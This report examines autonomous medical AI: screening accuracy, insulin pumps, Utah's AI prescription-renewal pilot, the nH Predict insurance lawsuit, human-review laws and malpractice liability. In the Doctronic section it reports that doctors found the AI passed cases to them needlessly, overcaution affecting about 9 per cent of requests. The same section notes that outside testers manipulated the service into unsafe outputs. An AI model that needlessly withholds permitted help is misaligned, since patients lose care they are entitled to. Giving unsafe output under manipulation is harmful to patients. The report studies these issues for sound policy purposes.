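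LumineticsCore was tested against the strongest standard of truth, because the experts saw things that the software couldn't. Chest X-ray studies often lack this advantage. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, for example, used a radiologist's report on the same film as the correct answer. If a tumour is hidden behind the heart and neither the radiologist nor the software sees it, the software's answer counts as correct. Researchers could find some of these errors by checking which patients later developed lung cancer. Skin studies have a similar gap, because doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless.

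A clinic that misses retinopathy can usually catch it the next year, but a missed melanoma can spread in the meantime. This is a good reason for NICE to want closer monitoring of DERM than the FDA required for IDx-DR, even if the two programs were equally accurate.

Finally, referral to a specialist protects patients only if they see one. In the trial with young people, 9 of the 25 who had a positive result did not see a specialist within six months. If a clinic buys the software without arranging appointments, some of the patients it diagnoses will go untreated.

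### Missed findings and unfamiliar patients

Critics object that a specialist looking for one disease may notice another. American regulations require the label of retinal software to warn against using it to screen for any other disease, and IDx-DR's label names glaucoma. In the pivotal trial, 11 participants had a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software didn't flag 6 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about 2 of those 6 had glaucoma. The software also didn't flag 13 of 26 people with changes that can be an early sign of macular degeneration, another cause of blindness.

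Someone who would otherwise have had no eye examination loses nothing by this, but someone who takes the negative result as proof of healthy eyes and cancels a full examination does. In the trial with young people, 57 per cent of the AI group said they were likely to choose an eye specialist for their next examination, compared with 80 per cent of the controls who had been to one. Only 15 controls answered, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but clinics should watch for it.

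Accuracy may also fall among patients who differ from those in the pivotal trial. Even within the trial, specificity was higher in people over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that younger retinas reflect more light, which the software can mistake for disease. This may explain the many false alarms among children and young adults.

Accuracy did not differ significantly by race in the trial. However, Black participants made up 47 per cent of the people with incomplete results and 28 per cent of those with complete results. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the two groups didn't differ significantly by race overall, but comparing those two percentages directly suggests the gap was probably not due to chance. The gap could have come from missing images on either the experts' side or the software's.

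The check on image quality can also fail, in which case the program won't pass doubtful cases to a person. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a different program in India. Human graders considered 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade, but the software rejected only 4. It found 78.9 per cent of the cases that needed referral, but only 26.5 per cent of those with swelling in the central retina.

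Supporters have a good reply to concerns about automation bias. When a program only assists a radiologist, its accuracy is a poor guide to the diagnoses patients will receive. Nobody changes LumineticsCore's result, so a trial of the software measures the diagnosis patients receive. Asking the family doctor to approve each result would add little, since many family doctors don't feel able to judge a retinal photograph.

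But automation bias can still affect whoever receives the diagnosis. A family doctor who reads "no abnormality" on a report may stop looking for the cause of a cough, and has no radiologist to ask about the image. Hospitals can reduce this risk by labelling the report as AI-generated, stating what the software did not assess, and letting the doctor request a human reading, as Nash and colleagues propose. The doctor still has to suspect that something is wrong before requesting a human reading.

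## May software prescribe or adjust treatment on its own?

The eye, chest and skin products stop at a diagnosis, and a person chooses the treatment, but other software treats patients directly. In 2016 the FDA approved the first insulin pump that adjusts its own dose during the day without anyone confirming each change. Ten years later, Utah agreed to let a chatbot renew prescriptions. A pump's sensor shows within an hour or two whether a dose is working, but a patient whose prescription is renewed by a chatbot might not use the chatbot again for three months.

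### Insulin pumps that set the dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, and too much can kill within hours. An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor, a pump and a control algorithm in a loop:

1. The sensor measures glucose under the skin, usually every five minutes.
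2. The algorithm predicts glucose for the next half hour or so from recent readings and the insulin still active in the body.
3. The pump raises, lowers or stops the flow of background insulin and, in some systems, adds an extra dose.
4. Later readings show the effect, and the algorithm adjusts again.

Control-IQ, an algorithm from Tandem Diabetes Care that the FDA authorised in 2019, shows how developers limit the dose. In its standard setting, it increases background insulin if it predicts glucose above 160 mg/dL, reduces it below 112.5 and stops it below 70. If the prediction exceeds 180, it can add a correction dose. Suppose it predicts 230 for a patient whose glucose falls by 40 per unit of insulin. Reaching the target of 110 would take 3 units, but Control-IQ gives 60 per cent of that, 1.8 units, minus an allowance for insulin still active. It then waits at least an hour before another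 correction. Corrections are limited in this way because the pump can give more insulin later but can't remove what it has already delivered.

If sensor readings stop for 20 minutes, Control-IQ stops making adjustments and the pump returns to background rates that the patient and clinic chose in advance. The patient still enters meals and can give a dose, stop the insulin or switch off the automation. The clinician therefore authorises the system and its settings, while the algorithm has limited authority over individual doses, and the patient can revoke it at any time.

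Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested Control-IQ in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019). They assigned 112 people to the algorithm and 56 to a pump and sensor that left dosing to the patient. The Control-IQ group's time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 per cent, while the other group's stayed at 59. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. However, one Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tubing that delivers insulin failed, a fault the algorithm can't correct by ordering more.

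A later system, the iLet, gives the patient less control. The user enters a body weight and describes each meal as usual in size, larger or smaller, but can't give a correction dose through the pump. In the Bionic Pancreas Research Group's 13-week trial (2022), average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over the previous few months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the iLet and stayed at 7.7 per cent with usual care. Severe low glucose was more frequent with the iLet (17.7 against 10.8 events per 100 person-years), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Patients can therefore benefit from a system they can barely adjust, though the trial was too small to show whether it is as safe as usual care.

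Insulin dosing is unusually well suited to delegation to software because no clinician could approve a decision every five minutes, nearly all patients want the same result, and the glucose sensor soon reveals most mistakes. Software that renews prescriptions gets much less of this feedback.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Doctronic is a New York company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. A 2024 law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend some state rules for companies that want to test AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. All parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

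Under the agreement, Doctronic's AI may authorise a renewal and send it to a pharmacist, and the state's licensing division will not treat this as unlawful practice. The division also promises not to discipline clinicians just for being named as the prescriber on these renewals, as long as they rely on the AI and have no direct contact with the patient. Once doctors stop reviewing each case, a renewal can carry the name of a doctor who has never considered it and who is protected from discipline for being named on it. The name may still give the renewal authority, as the specialist's signature did in the stroke case. Patients keep their right to sue Doctronic.

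To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares these details with records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works, and checks for side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It can renew the same dose for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass the case to a doctor if the records conflict, the case is complex or the patient may have a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor, and the pharmacist is told that the renewal came from an AI system.

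Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible. They include treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set from blood tests. The memorandum itself explains why blood tests matter for people on metformin and statins, which are also on the list.

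### Whether doctors still approve each renewal

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

In April, the Utah Department of Commerce confirmed in its reply to critics, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that a doctor approved every renewal before it was sent. Early press coverage had given the impression that the AI was already working alone. In January, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that the AI renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement", although it also mentioned an initial review. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over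 your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors still reviewed every renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

So doctors were still involved for at least the first seven months of the pilot that became famous for removing them. During that time the pilot was at level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, where a person authorises each action. The agreement allowed it to move to A3, the level at which the pump had already operated for years.

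The first phase includes few patients for the number of drugs it covers. If 250 patients were spread evenly, each drug would have one or two renewals, and in practice a few common drugs would account for most of the renewals. The signed agreement requires only 250 patients in total, although Becker's Hospital Review reports the requirement as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be a much stronger test.

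Suppose one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient. If each patient has one renewal, the chance that the first 250 include no such case is:

0.999^250 ≈ 0.78

Even after all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, there is a 29 per cent chance of having seen none. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a figure it must reach. The state has told its medical board that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase, so officials will have to decide what counts as safe enough.

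### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. Doctors thought the AI didn't need to pass on 31 per cent of the cases it had sent them.

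For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals, of which the first doctor accepted about 655 and questioned 65. A second doctor then reviewed only the questioned cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 that neither approved. But reviewing only the questioned cases can raise the level of agreement and cannot lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the other 655 and questioned 3 per cent, there would have been about 20 more disputed renewals.

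In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the doctors worked from information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask a patient on a blood thinner about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the doctor would have seen nothing wrong. A better test would have a doctor interview some of the same patients without seeing the AI's questions or conclusion. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could include such interviews.

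Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that the company and the state have also cited more than 99 per cent agreement. Doctronic's proposal to the state reports 99.2 per cent agreement on treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of them. Company researchers wrote the study, which did not test renewals.

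About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Because a doctor was approving every renewal, this gives little indication of how the AI would do alone. Outside testers who deliberately tried to manipulate the company's service got unsafe outputs from it, though the state thinks the pilot's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

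Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. Doctors considered the system overcautious in about 9 per cent of all requests, so this could help many patients. It would also raise the risk of missing problems. The state's office has said it is in no hurry.

### Is a renewal a new decision?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot in an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, and objected that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards. They also made a medical argument, quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, that patients who keep renewing without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds a patient's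 history or situation has changed after six months. For example, a blood thinner that was right when prescribed can be dangerous six months later if the patient has developed an ulcer.

The state replies that ordinary renewals rarely get the assessment the board describes. In its memorandum, the Office argues that covering doctors often approve queued requests after a limited look at the record, and that telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met. It admits that national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. Its other argument is about access to care. About 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and researchers have linked failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Renewals can prevent only some of those deaths, since many people stop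 taking their medicines because of side effects or cost.

Both sides can be right, since a renewal can call for a new decision that busy doctors often don't make. Which argument should prevail depends on the drug and on what the patient would do otherwise. Suppose 1,000 people are about to run out of a blood pressure drug and can't see a doctor for two months. For 20 of them, something has changed that makes the drug harmful, and the software catches half of these cases. It renews the drug safely for 980 people and wrongly for 10. This does more good than harm unless each wrong renewal is at least 98 times as harmful as a two-month gap in treatment. For a mild drug, the benefit outweighs the harm. But if all 1,000 people could see a doctor next week, the software would mainly save them time and money, and the 10 wrong renewals would be much harder to justify.

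The state doesn't yet know which kind of patient uses the service. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts", but that may include people who already have a doctor and return because the service is convenient.

Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without asking the prescriber when a patient suddenly runs out. The refill can cover 30 days or the amount last supplied. The chatbot therefore adds most for patients who need to keep renewing after that, when more time has passed and a new assessment matters more. A pharmacist can also measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, which Doctronic's AI can't do (quoted in Drug Topics, 2026).

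The state has partly accepted the board's argument. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, it proposed:

- questions about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before every renewal, with any positive answer going to a doctor
- a first renewal of only 30 days
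- a visit to a doctor at about 90 days and a doctor's review every six months after that, with current laboratory results on file

Under these rules, software renews prescriptions between visits, and a doctor regularly decides whether the treatment should continue. This division is sensible and closer to how the insulin pump works, because someone has to check the drug's effects.

For other drugs, the Office wants Doctronic to encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth visit, but to let them refuse both. It rejected a strict requirement because that would exclude some of the people with the least access to care. A compromise would allow one short renewal without records and require either the records or the visit before the next.

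### A device, a practitioner or neither

The legal objections come mainly from an article in the New England Journal of Medicine by Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh. One is that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device" under federal law, as reported by Public Citizen, an American consumer group. If so, Doctronic would need FDA authorisation unless an exemption or enforcement policy applied. The exemption for decision support doesn't seem to fit, because it covers recommendations to health professionals, and this software questions patients and can send a prescription to a pharmacy. A doctor's review in the first phase makes the pilot safer, but it doesn't turn the whole product into advice for doctors.

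Gerke and colleagues also object that it is unclear whether the "practitioner" required by federal law can be something other than a human. Under that law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. A drug dispensed without such a prescription counts as misbranded, and selling it is a crime. Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that a state waiver doesn't automatically make unproven medical technology lawful at the federal level.

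The wording of the waiver supports that view. Utah has promised not to take action against the AI for operating without a licence, but it hasn't licensed the AI. It is hard to see how that promise alone could make the AI "licensed by law". Doctronic could answer that each renewal names a licensed clinician. This is a strong answer in the first phase, when a doctor approves each renewal. In the later phases, a court would have to decide whether naming a clinician is enough if that clinician hasn't reviewed the case before the patient gets the drug.

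Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought permission from the FDA. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, has said that the state handles matters under its own authority and leaves the FDA to decide its own position. The agreement waives no federal law and makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permits it needs.

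The FDA has not resolved the matter. In January it declined to comment and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In July a spokesperson said only that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. But its two-axis proposal of August lists autonomous prescribing as an example, so the agency is at least considering whether to regulate software that prescribes.

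Some critics think device law is the wrong way to regulate this software. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published an argument that the FDA's rules suit products with a limited set of measurable tasks, and that a model able to interpret tests, set doses and counsel patients is more like a human practitioner. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the university, wants a system for licensing AI. Licensing would fit what the software does better than a waiver, but a doctor's licence requires years of supervised training and an examination, and nobody has agreed on the equivalent for a model that its developer can change quickly.

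A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill would therefore give Doctronic the legal status it lacks only after an FDA review, which it has not yet had. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

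### From renewals to new prescriptions

Meanwhile, Utah reached an agreement with Legion Health, an online psychiatry company, in the spring. On 5 October it announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI will renew long-term medicines under rules much like Doctronic's. Expect Fitness will use patients' questionnaire answers to diagnose pelvic floor problems and draft exercise plans for them. Nolla Health will prescribe for mild to moderate acne, and unlike the renewal services, it can start a treatment.

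HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla's service, in which patients scan their faces and enter their medical history. The software grades the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, writes a prescription that carries a clinician's name, and sends it to a pharmacy. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10 per cent each month.

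Nolla's software has more authority than Doctronic's because it makes the diagnosis and chooses the drug. It may still be safer, since the usual side effects of acne creams are redness and peeling, while a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. Ranking the pilots by how much the software decides could therefore put them in the wrong order of risk.

The state also seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the medical board before starting its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval before reducing human oversight. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that outsiders will help evaluate the programme, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University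 of Utah Health, have joined it. The American College of Physicians (2026) still wants doctors to oversee AI renewals. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company gradually adds functions to a product after officials have examined a more limited version. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss.

The federal government is funding a more ambitious system through ADVOCATE, a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which pays for high-risk medical research. The programme aims to build an AI agent that manages cardiovascular disease around the clock, including by changing medication, and a second AI system to supervise the first. Unlike Utah's pilots, it includes FDA authorisation in its plan from the start.

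Heart failure would be a reasonable place to try this, because some effects of treatment can be measured at home, as they are with insulin pumps. An agent that adjusts a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, could track the patient's weight and blood pressure each day. But the drug can damage the kidneys or lower potassium to a dangerous level, and the patient may feel nothing until the problem is serious. The agent would need a recent blood test before it raised the dose again, and a rule for what to do when the patient hasn't had one.

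## When must a human make the decision, and who answers for an error?

Some laws require a person to make certain decisions, whether or not the software involved is a medical device. The clearest examples come from health insurance, where a refusal to pay can end a patient's treatment as effectively as a doctor's order.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare insured him through Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide the public insurance for older Americans. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that the company paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

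His estate and other patients sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used this prediction in place of doctors' decisions and required employees to follow it or risk losing their jobs. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, which is about five hours for a 20-day stay. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff would have more room for exceptions but would still have to offset long stays with short ones.

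UnitedHealth denies the allegations. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, the company says, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors, who review the patient's records without relying on nH Predict.

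Even on this account, nH Predict may affect when care ends. Coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to stay, though the company says they rely on their clinical judgement to choose the final date. Payment can stop at each review. Suppose each review has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly ending a patient's care. A patient who has three reviews during a necessary stay, rather than one, then has a 27 per cent risk of losing care too early (1 − 0.9³). A prediction that brings reviews forward could therefore lead to more wrongful denials even if no doctor sees the prediction.

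The best-known figure in the case is a "90 per cent error rate", which the evidence doesn't support. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appeal win more than 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials would be wrong, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

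Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers give a firmer minimum. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that these insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed roughly one denial in ten. Some of the reversed denials may have been reasonable on the information available at the time, but the rate is high enough to cast doubt on the quality of the first review, whether or not it used AI.

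### What the court has to decide

In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on the subject. The two surviving claims concern the contract. UnitedHealthcare's policy documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, and the plaintiffs argue that software made those decisions.

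The case may therefore depend on what it means to "make" a decision. The company kept its promise if a doctor signed a denial after reading the patient's notes and could have refused to sign, but a court could find that it broke the promise if the doctor was expected to confirm a date that the software had produced. The claim also relies on a sentence that an insurer could leave out of next year's policy.

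The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence that could settle this. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and how much it expected to save. It need not disclose the source code, which seems sensible because the code would show how the program reached its estimate but not whether a doctor was free to depart from it.

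The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suggestive but doesn't isolate the software's effect, because the company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the program. The court also accepted that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which provide some of this care.

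No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether the plaintiffs may represent other members. UnitedHealth Group repeated its denials in September 2026 in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the request to certify a class and required the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. Those dates may be pushed back, because in its *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota moved one deadline and asked the parties for a proposal on extensions.

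*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid because they bought insurance with human review and got something less valuable. Under this theory of damages, a member could have a claim even if a doctor would have made the same decision as the software. UnitedHealth plans to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved.

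In a similar suit against Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that an automated system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If this is true, the doctors signed the denials without considering the patients. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs asked a California federal court on 30 October to certify a class of 3 million people.

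### What the insurance laws require of a reviewer

Lokken's coverage ended before the current Medicare rules took effect. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, published the rules in April 2023, and they apply to coverage from January 2024. An insurer must base a decision about medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances, including their medical history, their doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it.

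In February 2024, CMS told insurers how the rules apply to software like nH Predict. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end care based on that prediction alone. The rules thus separate prediction from decision. The prediction reflects what happened to similar patients, so the insurer must also consider whether this patient can now climb the stairs at home.

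Because the rule says "alone", however, an insurer could comply on paper by adding a few details from the patient's notes to the software's conclusion. Automation bias makes this more likely, because a reviewer who sees the predicted discharge date first may look for reasons to agree with it. A stronger rule would require the reviewer to record a conclusion before seeing the prediction.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter about who decides. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that determination. They must first review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's individual circumstances, which nobody could do in one second per claim.

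The ban on modifying care matters because an insurer can refuse part of a request without calling it a denial. If a doctor asks for 30 days of rehabilitation and software approves 14, the software has arguably modified the treatment. But software is allowed to approve a request in full. This difference is reasonable because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can injure the patient.

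SB 1120 would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California. The federal standards for Medicare Advantage override state laws, except those on licensing and insurers' solvency. Most of the claims in the Minnesota case failed for the same reason. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

In January 2026 CMS brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which had required advance approval for few services. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers selected services, including knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and some skin substitutes, in six states. Providers can ask for approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before payment. Technology companies run the reviews, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's requirements.

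CMS pays these companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work, so the clinician's employer has a reason to prefer refusals. If a company's share were 10 per cent, it would earn $1,000 by refusing a $10,000 procedure and nothing by approving it. Even if the clinician is conscientious, the employer decides how many cases each clinician gets and which ones the software presents as doubtful. CMS could check for bias by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

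### Therapy in Illinois and chatbots in New York

Illinois has gone further than the insurance laws by reserving therapeutic conversations for people. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, a licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work and, with some conditions, for tasks such as preparing notes. The therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

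A careless therapist could meet almost all of the Illinois rule's requirements for treatment plans just by signing them. But the rule doesn't allow AI to conduct the therapy conversation itself, however closely a therapist reviews it. The difference makes sense if the relationship is part of the treatment, or if a suicidal patient might come to harm before anyone reads the transcript. The drawback is that the law treats a harmful chatbot the same as one that helps people who would otherwise have no therapy.

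| Law or programme | What a person must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Consider the patient's history, notes and doctor's advice; review denials on medical grounds | How long a review must take, and whether software may suggest the answer first |
| California SB 1120 | Review the same kinds of evidence and make the determination personally | How insurers may reward or discipline reviewers |
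| WISeR | Make any decision to refuse a request | Whether the company's share of savings affects the review |
| Illinois therapy law | Conduct therapeutic communication; approve treatment plans | How closely the therapist must check a plan |

New York's proposals would affect products that no clinician supervises. In a 2026 Los Angeles Times opinion article, the emergency physician Hashem Zikry describes legislation that treats clinical AI like a person practising medicine without a licence. Senate Bill 7263 fits this description. It would make a chatbot's operator liable for advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not be a defence. New York was still considering the legislation when Zikry wrote, so it is a proposal, unlike the laws in the table.

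Zikry, who also works for a company that offers AI medical services, objects that many patients are choosing between AI and no care. He wants a uniform federal standard with independent evidence of safety, and thinks malpractice law can be adapted to AI. But patients with no other access to care also most need compensation if the advice harms them, so their lack of access is a reason for clear liability at least as much as for lighter regulation.

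### Liability when a clinician follows or rejects AI

Malpractice law in the United States is mostly based on negligence. An injured patient has to show that the clinician owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonable clinician in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances. Whether the clinician followed or rejected an AI's advice doesn't by itself determine whether they met this standard.

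Suppose a program marks a possible bleed on a brain scan. If the radiologist dismisses the mark and the patient has a bleed, or accepts a false mark and the patient is harmed by unnecessary treatment, a court asks whether a reasonable radiologist would have made the same mistake. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that the law therefore encouraged doctors to use AI mainly to confirm care they would have given anyway. But once most radiologists come to use a program and find it reliable, ignoring it becomes harder to defend.

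In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) used mock jurors to study how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. They gave 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage.

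In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The error was the same in every version of a case, but the researchers randomly varied what participants were told about the AI. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient.

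| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found an abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the AI had missed it too, this gave the radiologist little protection from blame unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed things. So a radiologist who gets a second opinion from AI takes on a new legal risk, because each disagreement leaves a record that a lawyer can later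 show to a jury.

The last row suggests that statistics can mislead jurors as well as inform them. If half of the AI's positive results are wrong, a flagged scan still has a 50 per cent chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. Yet this error rate made participants much more forgiving of the radiologist who missed a bleed. They may have taken it to mean that the AI was no better than a coin toss, but far fewer than half of scans show a bleed, so scans flagged by a coin toss would contain one much less often.

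Unlike a real jury, the online participants read only a short case, heard no expert witnesses and didn't deliberate. Most malpractice claims also end before a verdict. But radiologists may still respond to what they fear a jury would do. If they order more scans whenever the AI disagrees with them, patients will undergo tests prompted by fear of liability, and the radiologist's right to overrule the software will be less useful.

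### When the developer answers

A patient may also be able to sue the manufacturer under American product liability law for a defective design or an inadequate warning, but courts have not always treated software as a product. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer has often met its duty to warn by warning the doctor. The maker of assistive software can also argue that the doctor should have caught the error.

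That last argument is much weaker for software whose conclusion takes effect without a clinician's review. LumineticsCore's manufacturer accepts liability for it by contract, and the American Medical Association has long held that developers of autonomous systems should be held responsible for misdiagnoses their systems cause. This liability places the cost of errors on the company that can improve the software, and gives it a reason to have the software withhold doubtful results.

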